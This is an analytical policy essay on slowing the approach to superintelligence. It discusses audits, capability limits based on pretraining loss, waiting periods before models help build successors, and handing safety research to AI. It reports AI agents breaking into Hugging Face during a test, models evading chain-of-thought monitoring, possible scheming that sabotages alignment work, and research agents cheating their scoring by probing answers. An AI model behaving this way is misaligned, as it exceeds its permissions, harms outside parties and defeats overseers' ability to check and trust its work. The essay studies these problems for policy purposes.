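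Ball's main concern is that detailed plans would **lock in mistakes**. He doubts that officials could write safety standards that improve on what AI companies already do, and thinks trying would probably make matters worse. More advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from insurance. A law that classed the whole industry as "high-risk" could put software that reads scanned forms under the same rules as software that decides claims.

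Ball would rather have someone check that companies do what they say. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. Neither law provides a way to verify compliance. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law. No trusted body existed to settle the dispute, so people argued about it online.

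Ball proposes that private expert organisations, overseen by federal agencies, check companies' safety claims much as accountants audit their finances. He estimates that financial audits cost listed American companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. He admits that the industry could capture these organisations, or that their checks could become a formality. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion as their starting point, also want independent auditors, so Ball mostly objects to governments writing the standards themselves.

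Ball also told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it is supposed to respond to impulses the public feels. This is in tension with his own first post, where he compared the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and notices little difference. If voters can't see AI speeding up, they won't ask the government to respond.

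Talk of superintelligence as a prize could **feed a race**. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." Sinha (2026) quotes the speech in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* to argue that the language of superintelligence distorts how people understand AI and what they worry about.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks the danger comes from people who believe in it, because those who think humanity's fate depends on winning the race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and therefore wants the authorities to intervene against companies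 pursuing what he considers a fantasy.

Newport's evidence about motives comes partly from unnamed sources connected to the companies, and he concedes that OpenAI may simply have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public. The charge also applies to some plans more than others. A government that prepares to win a winner-take-all contest will probably encourage its rivals to do the same, whereas an agreement to share power whoever wins is meant to discourage them from doing so.

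### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early decades of the car, hardly anyone held manufacturers responsible for safety, and by the time the deaths had changed people's minds, whole cities depended on cars.

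The dilemma supports both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Sceptics can say that rules written today will be designed for the wrong systems. Planners can answer that if governments wait until they understand the systems, a few companies may already have made the important choices. The dilemma alone can't settle the argument, because the answer depends on how much time passes between discovering a problem and losing the chance to fix it.

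Governments that wait would have time to respond if the transition is slow, but they might not if it is fast. The argument that governments should wait because nobody can predict AI therefore depends on a prediction that the transition will be slow.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct. A reporting rule that lapses after two years unless legislators renew it would fit this advice. A permanent licensing system probably wouldn't, since licensed companies would soon have a strong interest in keeping it.

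### Planning for several futures

Planners reply that they don't have to bet on one forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* says that policymakers will have to make decisions under uncertainty. They can test a policy against several different futures before adopting it.

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five such futures in *The future of AI*. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes capabilities grow quickly or progress levels off, and in whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. The Centre states the assumptions behind each scenario and gives each one two endings, for ten outcomes.

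The method can be illustrated with openly released models, which anyone can download and alter. In the scenario called "Plateau", AI becomes useful but never reaches general intelligence. In one of its endings, open models keep prices low and allow communities to build tools in their own languages. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and hackers use the altered versions to overwhelm small companies and local governments. Governments then ban the open release of large models, but copies of the dangerous one are already everywhere. In "Big AI", the danger comes from restricting open models. The United States moves to do so after a series of deepfake crises, a few companies take control of the market, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them.

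An early ban on open models would therefore prevent a disaster in one of these futures but help cause a disaster in another. Better cyber-defences in town halls and small firms would be useful in all of them. A planner could fund the defences now, decide what evidence would justify a ban, and then draft the ban without enacting it.

This answers much of the complaint that the future is unpredictable, but it works only if the list includes something close to the real future. "Plateau" correctly predicted that coding agents would be routine by the middle of 2026, but it also predicted that capabilities would level off by the end of that year, which did not happen. A minister with ten endings to choose from may also be tempted to pick the one that justifies a policy already decided on.

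### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The economy has so far behaved much as the sceptics expected. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but agrees about its effects on work. He found that American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The automation of AI research has also been gradual, as they predicted, with no single starting point.

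Some evidence suggests that AI still lacks abilities that researchers need. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had worked on those questions reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging.

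The sceptics' case on capabilities weakened in 2026. Williams, who is sceptical about the speed of the transition, notes that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person was using the tool, and that a proof is much easier to check than most research. Even so, their expectation that AI would far outperform people at only a few real tasks now looks too cautious.

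Newport's dismissal of self-improving AI as a "rhetorical crutch" is also out of date. Two months after he wrote, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. According to Williams, METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. Even that rate of improvement is still far from superintelligence, so Newport may yet be right that nobody knows how to build one.

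The break-in at Hugging Face counts against a more basic part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from the use of AI in the wider world, and treated the speed of development as secondary. But OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test, so people outside an AI company have reason to care how it develops its systems, even before it sells them.

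The evidence is mixed on whether anyone can foresee the details. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. But one success is weak evidence, because many people write scenarios and readers remember the accurate ones.

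Some of the sceptics' clearest predictions are still unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Progress in mathematics doesn't test either claim. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will master existing benchmarks by 2028 but remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least the end of 2029.

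## Developers' proposals for capability limits and waiting periods

Leading developers expect superintelligence much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and since September 2026 senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the industry to slow its progress toward it. OpenAI proposes limits on model capabilities, which companies would raise as their safety methods improved. Anthropic's main proposal is a mandatory waiting period between finishing a model and using it to build a better one. Each company wants its rivals to accept the same rules, and neither has promised to do much on its own.

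### OpenAI's early case for a gradual transition

OpenAI argued for a slow approach in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). The company planned to release increasingly powerful systems, because people would learn more from using each one than from reading predictions about it. Governments could write rules and workers could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. The company wanted to avoid leaving society with only "one shot to get it right".

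OpenAI described the first AGI as a point on a continuum and thought progress would probably continue beyond it. If AGI could speed up its own development, the company expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even after a slow start. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. It also said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and to let outsiders review their plans before training.

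Gradual release prepares the public only for systems that the public can use. Companies now use their best models internally first, so the most important steps in a takeoff could happen out of public view, no matter how regularly a company updated its products.

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more than gradual release. In a post, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". They also named building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, called the combination somewhat awkward.

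### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants limits

Pachocki gave his own reasons in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He wrote that internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, and worried that nobody was prepared for them.

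Pachocki's most specific worry was about monitoring. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that something is wrong. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. He reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and the newest can do much more than earlier ones without writing anything down.

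Pachocki thought the best argument for building smarter models quickly was defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and the operators of critical systems have only a short time to find and fix weaknesses using the best available models. He did not think this justified racing ahead regardless of the consequences.

He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Meanwhile, OpenAI would keep directing its research towards self-improving AI, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's rivals can reason the same way, so none of them wants to be the only company bound by a limit.

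### Perplexity as a yardstick

To share a capability limit, developers need a common way to measure capability. In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as that measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It measures only the result of pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It does not measure the result of later training, which teaches the model to reason, write working code and behave as an assistant.

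To calculate it, testers take a text that the developer kept out of training. They record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of one half and one quarter, its loss would be about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

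Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that other methods mainly put it to use. This is plausible because good prediction often requires understanding. For example, a model can't reliably predict the next line of a program without some grasp of what the program does. Perplexity also stays useful for longer than most tests. Models soon get nearly full marks on a benchmark for a particular task, and the benchmark can't measure further progress.

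OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its private code. The German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) lists the main figures and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the table follow from the losses if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
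| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chains of thought, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

When OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts work on alignment could keep up. He expects more field-changing abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them.

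Developers may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the recent rate, a company starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in just over six. At the earlier rate, it would have needed about three years.

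Ten months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the trend may not be entirely real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

### How a limit would work, and what OpenAI left out

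Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a capability limit based on loss and other measurements. None would cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then move on to the next limit and a new milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, so OpenAI would have to replace this weakening safety tool before building a much stronger model.

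Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea OpenAI's backing on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

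They also explained why the limits should apply to every developer. A cautious company loses ground to a reckless one, and Altman and Brockman said that pausing the training and testing of its best models in September had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would remove that disadvantage if every developer kept to them.

The proposal has large gaps. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also did not set a date for companies to sign up. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

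Downes is right that the proposal doesn't yet restrain anyone, but it offers a measurable trigger and a condition for lifting the limit, and many plans have neither. Its most urgent gap is that it doesn't specify a number for the limit. To stop short of the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises, companies would have to set the limit at 0.70 or above. OpenAI could reach that point in less than half a year if the recent trend continued, so negotiations that took a year would end too late.

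Choosing a loss limit is hard because nobody can tell from the loss which abilities will appear at which level. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart any of the past abilities would fall. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Near the minimum, a tiny improvement could come with a large jump in ability. A cautious agreement would therefore need smaller and smaller steps between its limits, but no one knows where the steps should start to shrink.

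The milestone is also open to dispute, because a company under pressure to continue could declare its new monitoring method good enough, and the proposal gives no one else the authority to overrule it. A better version would describe the test in advance. For example, outside researchers might train a model to misbehave secretly and check how often the company's monitors caught it.

### Anthropic's objections to a perplexity limit

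Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

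The companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on the company's own code, and some code is easier to predict. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Two companies could both report a loss of 0.80 even if one was well ahead.

An outside evaluator could solve part of this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. Even then, a company whose training data happened to resemble the text would get a better score. Mowshowitz thinks the problem can wait because the change in each company's figures over time matters most at first. Those changes would be enough to show that a company was speeding up, but not to enforce a common limit, which requires every company to stop at an equivalent point.

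Kaplan's other main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's capability index GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below a loss of 0.90, they could have built both models.

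Kaplan expects that companies facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". One possible reason is that, as Pachocki wrote in his September essay, a model that appears well aligned can learn to bend its reasoning to justify whatever achieves its goals if developers train it hard enough on very difficult ones. A perplexity limit could therefore steer companies towards the kind of training most likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

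Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue despite the cap. On an index of capabilities, models whose perplexity stayed the same improved 52% as fast as the best models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Work that would otherwise take two years would take just under four.

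Ivanov stresses that his result may not transfer to those models, especially if a cap gave companies a new reason to spend heavily on later training. Mowshowitz notes a more extreme case at OpenAI, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were built almost three years apart but differ little on the published chart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from other sources.

Pachocki had already conceded most of these points, including that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. He proposed using loss alongside other measurements, and Kaplan's example shows why those are essential. Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect for a single rule. A workable agreement might combine a limit on loss with a limit on reinforcement learning, such as a cap on the compute companies devote to it. Kaplan also raises the possibility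 of evaluators working inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions. Either kind of limit would need such evaluators, since each company now calculates its own score.

### Anthropic's case for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong together. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

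Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too soon because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believes one or two more years before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used them well.

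Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree with their governments on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei warned that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

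In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a dangerous model from being released or used inside the company, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

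Part of Amodei's proposal is close to OpenAI's. He also favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone could use it without contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a safety argument is good enough.

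Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but rejects the strategy behind them. Amodei says that Anthropic can influence its competitors to adopt safer practices, and that it has more influence if it leads the field. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still far from adequate.

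The two also differ over whether to halt AI development. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because it would forgo AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

The most concrete proposal in Amodei's essay is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model could build its successor without anyone intervening or understanding how, and that successor could do the same. Amodei thinks no company should allow this, so he wants a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly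 more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which nuclear engineers lower into a reactor to slow the reaction. The comparison fits in one respect, because waiting would set a company back most when each new model made research much faster, which is also when the loop would be most dangerous. If AI contributed little to research, the rule would have little effect on the company.

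Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it will apply after the training of each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei's wording would still let Anthropic use the new model for safety research during those two weeks. This might be the policy's best feature, because safety teams could do research with the company's strongest model before the capabilities teams could use it.

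Safety research may be difficult to separate from capabilities research in practice. OpenAI called the division a false dichotomy in 2023, and Pachocki wrote this September that advances in one have usually depended on advances in the other. For example, a better way to train a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful. Under the voluntary version of the waiting period, Anthropic would have to decide which projects the wait covered.

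A legally required waiting period that applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" would give companies a reason to improve their models in steps too small to trigger it. Lawmakers could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, so that small improvements would add up.

### How much time the waits would add

Suppose six more generations of models separate today's systems from one that its developer could no longer stop. If the waits simply add up, 14-day waits would total 84 days, or nearly three months, and 90-day waits would total 540 days, or about 18 months.

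A waiting period would set a company back by less than its full length, because research would continue during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that the company could keep using its best deployed model, which would be only slightly behind the new one. The company would lose only the extra speed. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/s) days. If the new model doubles the speed, a 90-day wait causes a 45-day delay, since the old model spends 90 days on work that the new one would have done in 45. If it makes research only 20% faster, the delay is 15 days.

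Over six generations, the totals are:

| Length of each wait | Waits simply add up | Each model doubles research speed | Each model adds a fifth to research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

The delay would shrink further if the company would have spent part of the wait testing the model anyway, or if the rule didn't cover all six models. It would approach the simple total only if research stopped during each wait, or if the new models were so much better than the old ones that work done with the old ones hardly mattered.

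More detailed models give results in the same range. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff simulation and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Lifland, using the project's own modelling, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

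Lifland's estimates for the longer waits assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, assumptions he calls generous. He also warns that his figures are midpoints of very wide ranges. The simulations share an origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the basic reason for the small delays is that work continues with a slightly older model, and this does not depend on the details of any simulation.

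These delays fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds about two days of total delay, so even one extra year would probably require waits of about six months. Amodei's proposal allows an agency to lengthen the wait, but by his account American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to wait, a rule strong enough to add a year could use up their entire lead. The speed limit would then depend on an agreement with China, the hardest of his three steps.

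In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a harsher criticism. He multiplied Anthropic's 14 days by six generations, a number he considered optimistic, and concluded that Amodei was offering humanity less than three extra months before a probable catastrophe. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the second essay, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

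Häggström knows that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt it without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would answer that a company which falls behind loses its influence over the rest, and that less careful developers would carry on. That answer is stronger against a complete stop than against a 60-day wait, which by Lifland's and by Gould and Bostock's estimates would delay Anthropic by much less than 60 days. Lifland is more positive than Häggström about the 14-day wait, because he considers the delay small but worth having and thinks the experiment will give Anthropic practice at waiting.

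Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation. It also needed time to protect the model's weights, the numbers required to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

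Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Both men may be right, since they are measuring different things. Six weeks can matter a lot to customers choosing between rival products, and it gives the security team that time to work before there is a new model to steal. But the postponement does little to slow the underlying research, which continues throughout. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial disadvantage for security than that it is slowing the approach to superintelligence.

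Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are little evidence of what a wait of several months would cost, but they weaken the claim that shareholders will not tolerate any delay.

### The other large developers

A common limit would also have to cover Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. DeepMind's researchers have contributed mainly analysis. Genewein and colleagues recommend identifying thresholds in advance, and KIberblick cites a January paper in which other DeepMind researchers showed that lower perplexity does not automatically make a model better. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its loss figures, and KIberblick considers the real test of Pachocki's idea to be whether other companies publish theirs. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft put his name to Chan and colleagues' request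 that governments consider limiting how fast capabilities rise, but in a personal capacity. If Meta or xAI stayed outside an agreement, every company inside it would be at a disadvantage for being cautious, which is the problem Altman and Brockman want shared rules to remove.

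## Leaving the safety research to AI systems

Waiting periods and capability limits help only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer, and several developers expect AI systems to do much of that work. They plan to build an AI about as good as a human researcher, have it work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, and then give the successor the same job. People would have to align only the first system without AI help. Leaving political and social problems to superintelligence also depends on this plan, or something like it, succeeding first.

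### How the loop would work

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute describe the plan step by step before criticising it. In their version, developers start with an AI agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that it isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Many copies of the agent then work with human researchers on how to align the next model, and together they estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the company puts the new model to work, partly on assessing the model after it. People do less of the research in each round and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

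Each AI system that helps with the research has to be trustworthy, because a scheming one could sabotage the work meant to expose scheming in its successor. Small risks also add up as each system helps assess the next. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, six assessments would all be right about 74% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, all six would be right about 94% of the time.

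People also have to be able to check the helper's work, or have some other good reason to rely on it. And safety research has to keep pace with the research that makes models more capable. Suppose that without AI's help a company needs C months to build its next model and S months to learn how to align it. If AI makes the building c times as fast and the safety research a times as fast, the safety work is ready in time only if

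S ÷ a ≤ C ÷ c

Suppose that building a new model and doing the safety research for it each take a year today, and that AI speeds up building fourfold but safety research only twofold. The model is then ready after three months and the safety research after six, so the company has to wait three months or go ahead without the safety results. If the safety research took longer than building to begin with, AI has to speed it up by more than it speeds up building for both to finish at the same time.

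### From superalignment to the automated researcher

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a version of this plan in 2022. The company formally adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had already secured.

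The team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic, where he still works on automating alignment research.

OpenAI kept the idea of automating safety research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". OpenAI had once hoped to solve the alignment problem within the old team's four years, which would have ended in July 2027, eight months before it now expects to have the automated researcher. In the same document, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI that is also aligned, and that it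 can't assume safety work will keep pace. It promises to slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

Pachocki also wants AI's help with theory. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he thinks researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without stronger AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that if AI becomes able to build its own successors, people will move most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" of AI systems. Well-aligned models might then find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic counts the outcome among the things it is least certain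 about.

### What AI researchers have done so far

The best-known test of the idea is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had made popular. This problem stands in for the one people will face when they supervise systems smarter than themselves.

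The weak teacher was a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was a newer one about eight times its size. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers measured how much of the gap between teacher and student each training method closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

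Here the "best possible score" is the student's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a result of 1 means it reached the best possible score.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked in parallel, each from a different starting direction, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. One method that scored 0.93 looked inside the student for patterns that seemed to track the truth, and gave more weight to the teacher's answers that matched those patterns.

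The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test.

Some of the agents cheated. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

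The results also generalized poorly. The best method worked on mathematics and programming problems too, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. In the trial closest to real use, the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, though Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly.

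A second Anthropic experiment came closer to the loop. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents work on ten known faults, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each method the agents tried got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the final test for each fault, and the leading method improved the model's score on that test in all ten cases.

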